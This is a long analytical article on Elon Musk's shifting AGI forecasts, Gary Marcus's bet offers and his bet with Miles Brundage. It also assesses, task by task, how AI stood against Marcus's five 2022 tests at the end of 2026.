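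Musk made his broadest claim in Riyadh that October, when he said AI would match any person at any task "possibly within the next year or two", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg (2024) and New Atlas' *Elon Musk*. Taken literally, that includes plumbing and nursing. Marcus replied that his million-dollar offer "stands", according to Mind Matters' *AI analyst Gary Marcus calls out Elon Musk on AI hokum*.

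The deadlines for both 2024 forecasts have now passed. The yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* rated a version of the April forecast "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to judge. A system can be far better than any person at one kind of problem and worse than most people at another, and the word "smarter" doesn't specify how to weigh the two. The Riyadh claim is easier to judge. Its two years ran out in October 2026, and about a month earlier the roboticist Rodney Brooks had told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a human. Musk did say "possibly", so the miss counts less against him than breaking a firm promise would.

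### "Next year for sure"

In 2025 Musk stopped hedging. He said digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year: "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure." That set a deadline of 31 December 2026.

At Davos on 22 January 2026, Musk extended his deadline by a year. He said AI smarter than any human might come by the end of 2026 and "no later than next year", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

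On 31 August Musk replied to Guillermo Rauch, head of the software company Vercel, that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at "anything digital", meaning work that doesn't involve "shaping atoms". Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) lists coding, research, writing, legal work and design among the work this would cover. Marcus said that Musk had essentially just pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027, and offered the million dollars again. Marcus is right about the date, but the new claim explicitly leaves out physical work, so it is much narrower than the one from Riyadh.

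Musk dropped the limit to digital work about three weeks later. In September, the AI researcher François Chollet reposted his 2021 forecast that almost every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk replied that this had been too conservative and that AI would surpass humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or, at the latest, 2028, according to Jin's *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (2026). An English report, Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026), gives the same dates.

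| When | What Musk forecast | Latest date he allowed | Position in early December 2026 | Marcus's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | "Surprised" if no AGI | 2029 | Open | $100,000, raised to $500,000 with others |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025, or April 2026 in the looser version | Missed, though "smarter" is vague | $1 million, raised to $10 million by Hankejh |
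| October 2024 | AI "possibly" able to do anything any human can | October 2026 | Missed | $1 million, repeated |
| 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Less than a month left | – |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2027 | Open | – |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open | $1 million, offered again |
| September 2026 | AI better than humans in all fields | 2028 | Open | – |

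The firm limits moved from 2026 to 2027 and then to 2028 within two years. Musk's date for AI to overtake humanity as a whole has slipped too. In April 2024 he expected AI's "sentient compute", a term Marcus said he didn't understand, to exceed that of all humans in five years, which meant 2029. At Davos he said AI would be smarter than all of humanity in 2030 or 2031. By July 2026 he was again saying about five years, in an interview with *The Economist*, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026). That puts the date at 2031.

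This looks a lot like the self-driving record, except that even Musk's latest limit, 2028, falls before the year he named in 2022. That 2022 forecast could still come true, and it no longer looks unusual next to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The missed AGI dates that Marcus can hold against Musk all come from later forecasts.

### Why Musk expects it so soon

Musk explained his reasoning most fully in the April 2024 interview. He said the amount of AI hardware coming online was growing "by a factor of 10 every year, if not every 6 to nine months". He added that there were also "many, many software breakthroughs" and that the resulting curve "looks insane".

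At those rates, the world would have had roughly 50 to 200 times as much AI hardware by the end of 2025. The low figure is for tenfold growth every year, and the high one is for tenfold growth every nine months. But Musk never said how much hardware it takes to make an AI smarter than a person, so the growth rate supports a prediction of "soon" but not one as specific as "the end of next year".

In Riyadh, Musk left out hardware and said that AI itself was getting "10 times better per year", which would make it 10,000 times better in four years. He admitted this was difficult to quantify. Marcus objected that Musk had named no measure of "better" and had ignored possible shortages of data and computing power. He asked whether o1, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, was 100 times better than GPT-4, and said OpenAI's own data showed it wasn't. The comparison was a little unfair, because the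 two models came out about 18 months apart, and tenfold growth a year would make o1 only about 30 times better. Marcus's main objection still holds, since nobody can check a multiple of an undefined quantity. Musk was right that progress would stay fast, as this year's results in mathematics show.

Musk acknowledges physical limits. In 2024 he said a shortage of advanced chips was holding back the training of Grok 2, a model from his company xAI. Grok 2 needed about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and he expected Grok 3 and later models to need 100,000. He thought electricity would be the next constraint. By January 2026 he was predicting that manufacturers might soon make more chips than anyone could power. That prediction was about how widely companies could deploy AI, which matters less for when the first superhuman system appears.

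Musk has answered complaints about his record. "I'm often optimistic on timing," he said in Riyadh, but he added that the press reports it when he is late and not when he is early. He cited Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was planned to take about a year and a half and took 11 months, and its Nevada factory, which took 18 months instead of two years. He also cited xAI's Colossus computing cluster, where the company got 100,000 chips running in 122 days. The complaint about the press is fair, and a full tally of his forecasts would look better than a list of his famous misses. But he was early on construction projects, where engineers already know what a finished factory looks like. AGI, like self-driving, depends on solving research problems, which nobody can schedule the way they schedule construction. Colossus is good evidence that Musk can get computing power quickly, but much weaker evidence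 about what xAI will achieve with it.

### The bet that Miles Brundage took

Marcus did make a bet on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and expected rapid progress. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

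Four of the tasks come from the 2022 challenge: the film, the novel, the code and the proofs. The others are:

- writing short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts;
- mastering the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases;
- writing Pulitzer-calibre books;
- writing Oscar-calibre screenplays;
- making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

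Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in hardware. They also settled points that Marcus's offers to Musk had left open. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet, and may take months to do so. Developers may not use ten completely separate systems for the tasks, but they may adapt a system to a task at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers that rely only on mathematics already in formal libraries, or close to it.

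At 10 to 1, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning to come out ahead on average, while even a 10% chance would be enough for Marcus. The two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from those odds, which they say reflect Brundage's confidence. The odds matter even less because both men promise to donate their full amounts whoever wins. Charities will get $22,000 either way, and the winner will choose which ones. Brundage has promised ten times as much as Marcus, but neither man can save money by winning, so they are mainly staking their reputations.

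The Brundage bet is a better test than any of the offers to Musk because it has a named opponent, a deadline and agreed judges, and Marcus could realistically lose it.

### What Musk's silence shows

Marcus says Musk never replied to any of the offers. Musk's staff also didn't answer when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about the 2024 bet. Musk had probably heard of at least one offer, given the press coverage. He certainly knew of the wider argument. In a 2025 commentary for Fortune, Marcus counts Musk among those who publicly ridiculed his claim that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and recalls that Musk was still sharing a meme about it in June 2024.

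Wadhwa and Marcus argued in 2022 that people who promote AI's near-term prospects should "stand by their claims". They said Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit that it was a hunch. This is a good principle because Musk's forecasts influence investors and the public, and a bet would have forced him to say what he meant by AGI and who would judge it.

But they left out a third possibility, that Musk believed the forecast but didn't think the bet was worth the trouble. Wadhwa and Marcus called half a million dollars "chump change" for him. If he was 90% sure of winning the $1 million bet, his expected gain was $800,000, which he would hardly notice, and he faced a 10% risk of very public embarrassment. Accepting would also give a persistent critic years of publicity. Marcus had also set the terms, although in 2022 he invited Musk to negotiate them.

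The 2024 refusal is even weaker evidence of what Musk believes, because he was likely to ignore the offer whether or not he was sincere. Marcus wrote at the time, "If I were Elon, I wouldn’t take the bet either." On a prediction market set up by one of his readers, 93% of participants, including Marcus, expected Musk not to accept. If a sincere Musk would have ignored the offer 95 times out of 100, and an insincere one 99 times, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should lower the chance that he was sincere from 50% to 49%.

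The 2024 offer did show how much Musk had claimed. A single counterexample could prove his forecast wrong, and few of the people repeating it seem to have noticed how strong a claim that made it. Marcus could have made that point without offering any money.

Musk has staked far more than $1 million on AI by building xAI, which is some evidence that he expects a great deal from it, but not that he believes AGI will arrive in a particular year. An investor who expected AGI in 2035 might build the same data centres, and early dates help a company that is raising billions. His closing words at Davos are a better guide to how far to trust his dates. He told the audience that, for quality of life, it is better to "err on the side of being an optimist and wrong" than to be a pessimist and right.

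## How Marcus's five tests stand at the end of 2026

On a strict reading, AI had passed none of the five tests in Marcus's 2022 challenge by December 2026. On a lenient reading, it had passed three (the novel, the code and the proofs), which is as many as Musk would need to win. The challenge is about 2029, so AI has at least two more years to pass more of the tests.

### Following a film

To pass Marcus's film test, AI must follow both a film's plot and its characters' motives. In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about 61 popular films from 1963 or earlier. They then dropped questions until leading models, given only a film's title and year, did no better than guessing. That left 628 questions with four options each. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given the full video and audio, answered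 61.1% correctly. Team members who had not written the questions watched ten of the films and scored 82.0%, apparently on the question set before any were dropped.

Some of the questions, such as where the camera is when a character enters a room, go beyond Marcus's test. But Gemini scored 48.1% with only a transcript of the dialogue, so watching the film added just 13 points.

*LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) came closer to what Marcus had in mind. It contains 6,327 open questions about what characters in 94 recent films know and believe. One is how Logan's trust in Wade changes during *Deadpool & Wolverine*, and the answer depends on scenes spread over 83 minutes. Each question has a list of claims that a full answer must include. The best model given the films with subtitles included 28% of those claims on average. The best model given the screenplay included only 51%,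 so poor visual perception does not fully explain the low scores.

Shaar and colleagues tested only open models, showed them one frame every five seconds without sound, and reported no human score for comparison. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026 on video, and those might do much better, but the published results do not meet the film test.

### Reading a novel

The test on novels is the same as the one on films, except that the AI must also answer "reliably" and go beyond the literal text. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage collected on the archive page *Gary Marcus*, took it to mean a new novel that nobody has yet discussed online, since a model could otherwise repeat what critics have written.

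Length used to be the main obstacle. *SagaScale* (2026) tested 12 models on whole novels, which averaged more than 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in English. Most struggled, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, and it was far from the best model available by the end of the year.

Going beyond the literal text is harder to measure. For *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), linguists and literary scholars wrote 236 questions about language and literature, and people assessed the answers of 17 models. The stronger models were fairly good at logical inference and at following conversations. They were weaker on style and literary framing, which many ordinary readers would also find difficult. But they also had trouble with tasks that a competent reader of novels can handle, such as working out who or what a word refers to and answering questions that rest on a false assumption.

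*Attention Flows* (2026) compared summaries of novels and found that models differ systematically from people in how they connect a summary to the book. A different summary isn't necessarily wrong, so this is weak evidence of failure.

The novel test is arguably met. *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could "perhaps pass" a similar task by the end of 2025, and models have improved since. But none of these studies shows a model answering subtle questions about unseen novels as dependably as a careful reader.

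### Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen

AI has clearly not passed the kitchen test. The forecasting site Metaculus expanded Marcus's one-line test into a checklist, which Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* reproduces. A robot must prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes in at least three kitchens absent from its training. It may fail on at most 1% of the dishes and take at most 30% longer than a professional. It gets up to a week to learn where things are.

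Robots fall far short of this even in simulated kitchens. *RoboCasa365* (2026), which presents a kitchen simulator, reports that when its best model tried to sear meat, it typically failed to turn on the burner, chose the wrong one, or put the pan in the wrong place. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports the simulator's official re-evaluation of another model, in which the robot completed a kettle-boiling task in 7 of 30 attempts, turned off the stove in 4, and never managed to get the toast.

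A stronger result came in November. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that controlled a robot through chains of up to fifteen subtasks in simulated kitchens it had not seen before. The agent completed every simple task in at least three of five attempts, but it failed all five attempts at each of four longer tasks, including making iced lemonade and putting leftovers in a bowl.

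In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, and a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Factory work differs from cooking because it repeats much the same job, while a cook has to do many different ones in sequence. If a dish took fifteen steps, and a robot succeeded at each 96% of the time and couldn't recover from mistakes, it would finish only about 54% of its dishes. To meet Metaculus' 1% limit, it would have to get each step right more than 99.9% of the time.

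### Writing bug-free code

Length is no longer the obstacle in Marcus's code test. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated about 535,000 lines of his project Bun into the programming language Rust in 11 days. That is more than fifty times the length Marcus specified. But the port doesn't meet the test as he worded it, because Claude worked from existing code, which specifies a program far more exactly than ordinary language can, and its only supervisor was the engineer who knew that code best.

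Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark removes part of this advantage. The model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code or using the internet, and the result must pass tests that the model never saw while working. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI believes the hardest MirrorCode tasks would take a human engineer months without AI. But the model still had a finished program to imitate, while a non-expert who wants new software often can't say exactly what it should do.

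Reliability is a bigger weakness. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a researcher describes two large software projects in which AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. The researcher had spent an hour or two writing guidance and still had to remind the AI of its priorities. One of the programs rivalled a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. The researcher predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on easily checked tasks that take a person years, but 90% of the time only on those that take hours or days.

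The remaining term is "bug-free". Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* calls it "silly" and "untestable" and adds the word "reasonably". The change is sensible, because testing can reveal bugs but can't show that none remain, and human teams don't ship flawless programs of this size either. AI arguably writes code about as sound as a good team's when the requirements are clear and the results are easy to check. The code test is not met if "bug-free" is taken literally and the user is a novice.

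### Formalising proofs

AI has come closest to passing the proof test. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had first proved in 1995 in a 129-page paper. Claude wrote it largely by itself in 11 days, in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform that Claude used, the work took 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines. That is more than five times the length of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) said a week later that the feat had "hardly caused a stir".

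Mathematicians now also have computer-checked versions of new results, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. But Marcus's test covers "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature", and one famous theorem, formalized with a special platform, doesn't show that AI can formalize any published proof.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) tried something much closer to that in *Paper2Lean*. Their system takes the PDF of a research paper, extracts its definitions and theorems, works out which depend on which, and writes the whole paper in Lean. They ran it on 20 papers, and all 20 resulting projects passed Lean's checks with no gaps in the proofs.

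Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem it proves is the one in the paper. A system can pass Lean's checks by adding an assumption that the paper doesn't make and that turns a hard theorem into an easy one. Four experts compared the Lean statements with the originals and found 473 of 494 (95.7%) faithful. The 21 errors were in seven of the 20 papers, so the system got the other 13 entirely right before anyone corrected it.

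All 20 papers also came from one field, mathematical optimisation, and Bai and colleagues first built a library of background results for it. The material in *Beyond the Library* (2026) is more varied. It covers the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Only two of the seven proofs rely solely on Lean's own basic rules, while the other five also assume some further statements.

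The proof test is arguably met. AI can formalise proofs as hard as almost any in the literature and can process ordinary papers in bulk with few errors. But nobody has yet shown that it can do so dependably across mathematics, which the word "arbitrary" in the test requires if taken literally.

### The score under each reading

| Test | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
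| Film | Not met | Not met | Whether newer models would close the gap with people |
| Novel | Not met | Met | How often a "reliable" reader may go wrong |
| Kitchen | Not met | Not met | None |
| Code | Not met | Met | What "bug-free" means, and whether an expert may help |
| Proofs | Not met | Met | Whether "arbitrary" means every field |
| Total | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | |

On the lenient score, Marcus would win if a judge rejected any one of the three passes. A judge would most likely reject the one for the novel, because the evidence for it is weakest.

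The result could also depend on the requirement Marcus added in 2024, that one system must pass all three. Claude has written large programs and formalised a major theorem, and it can read a novel, so a single model could plausibly attempt all three. But different versions of Claude did the coding and the proof, with different tools, and the model that stood out at reading in *SagaScale* was Google's. Marcus doesn't say what counts as one system. The requirement is probably achievable if he means the underlying model, but nobody has met it if the system includes the special software built for each job.

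Forecasters have long expected Marcus to lose this challenge. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* listed a 96% chance that AI would pass more than two of the tests before 2030. The novel test stood at 99% and the proof test at 90%. The film test was at 99% in December 2024, according to Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*. Only the cooking test looked doubtful, at 26% in 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*.

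These forecasts are nearly two years old, and the evidence since then supports some better than others. AI's progress on proofs makes the 90% forecast look too low. The 99% forecast for film looks overconfident, since the best published score on that task is still about 20 points below people's.

### The ten Brundage tasks

On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of Brundage tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Four of the ten tasks overlap with the tests above, though the wording differs. The film task is harder than the 2022 version, because AI must also summarise the story without spoilers and know when to laugh. The task about novels is a little easier, because it covers only what would be clear to ordinary people.

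For the proofs, Marcus and Brundage require 20 successes out of 20, on papers from different areas of mathematics. *Paper2Lean* reports 13 out of 20 in a single area, which is well short of that. A system would need to get about 97% of papers entirely right to have a 50% chance of a perfect score. The comparison is a little harsh, since the experts marked every formalised statement in each paper and the system didn't use the strongest model available by then.

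AI has also made progress towards mastering new video games quickly. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI progress, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after months of play, and a newer Claude model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Neither game is new, and both have many guides online. In *Slay the Spire 2*, a recent card game, agents using software built for that game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one.

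The best candidate for a Nobel-calibre discovery is the Navier–Stokes solution, which OpenAI published six days after Marcus's post. A judge would have to decide whether a prize-winning proof in mathematics counts as a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery.

The remaining four tasks are to write biographies, legal briefs, books and screenplays. Planned Obsolescence calls AI agents' writing "poor", and Marcus says AI still makes things up, which would rule out the biographies and the briefs.

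Marcus's figure of "approximately zero" was defensible if a task counts only when AI does it reliably and in full. A lenient judge would give AI perhaps two to four of the ten. The figure also doesn't show how close AI came on some of the tasks it failed, since a system that renders 95.7% of statements faithfully scores the same as one that can't begin the task.

To win, Brundage needs AI to manage eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four of the tasks call for the abilities of the most gifted people, so AI must manage at least two of those four. In the January 2025 listing, Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Alexander thought Brundage had agreed to terms that were too easy on Marcus. He wrote that Marcus's public statements suggest modern AI is mostly hype, while the bet lets Marcus claim victory even if AI makes a Nobel-quality discovery but can't write a prize-winning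 book.

### Marcus's own forecasting record

Marcus's short-term forecasts have held up much better than Musk's. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus sorted his predictions by confidence and reviewed the previous year's. He was highly confident that AGI would not arrive in 2025 and that no single system would solve more than four of the Brundage tasks that year. *2025 in AI predictions* scored the second prediction as correct.

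Those were fairly safe predictions, however. Anyone who says each year that AGI won't arrive will be right until it does, and having been right so far is little help in predicting when that will be. Some of his other forecasts are as hard to check as Musk's. Marcus called his seven main predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", but they included "modest" profits and very little "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors, and he gave no figure for either. He also wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year when AI companies' valuations started to fall, which no outcome could contradict.

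Marcus has admitted some errors, including being "flat out wrong about investors" when he doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round, let alone at a valuation above $150 billion.

When Marcus is wrong, he tends to underestimate AI, whereas Musk overestimates it. Alexander noted in 2022 that later models had soon fixed most of the flaws Marcus listed in earlier ones. That spring Marcus had called compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly, "the wall", because an image generator couldn't reliably draw a red cube and a blue cube as described. Alexander bet one of his readers that by June 2025 an image model would correctly draw at least three of five elaborate scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Within months, Alexander declared victory. Marcus objected that five examples prove little, and Alexander partly agreed but later announced that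 he had "really" won.

Marcus also replied that Alexander had misrepresented him. He had called the models' failures evidence against the current approach, but never proof, and he put the chance of reaching full AGI without a fundamentally new approach at 10%. That forecast is still unresolved.

Benjamin Todd charged in 2025 that Marcus lists things AI can already do. That charge doesn't apply to the five tests, which were all well beyond AI when Marcus set them. In July 2026 Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, praised Marcus for being concrete but not for being accurate. The praise fits the five tests, since few critics of AI have named tasks and a year.

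Marcus also predicted separately that AI would fail each of the five tests in 2029, so he could win the challenge and still be wrong about two of them. His prediction about the proofs is likely to fail first, because *Paper2Lean*'s remaining errors are the kind that better models and a second check of each statement could remove well before 2029.
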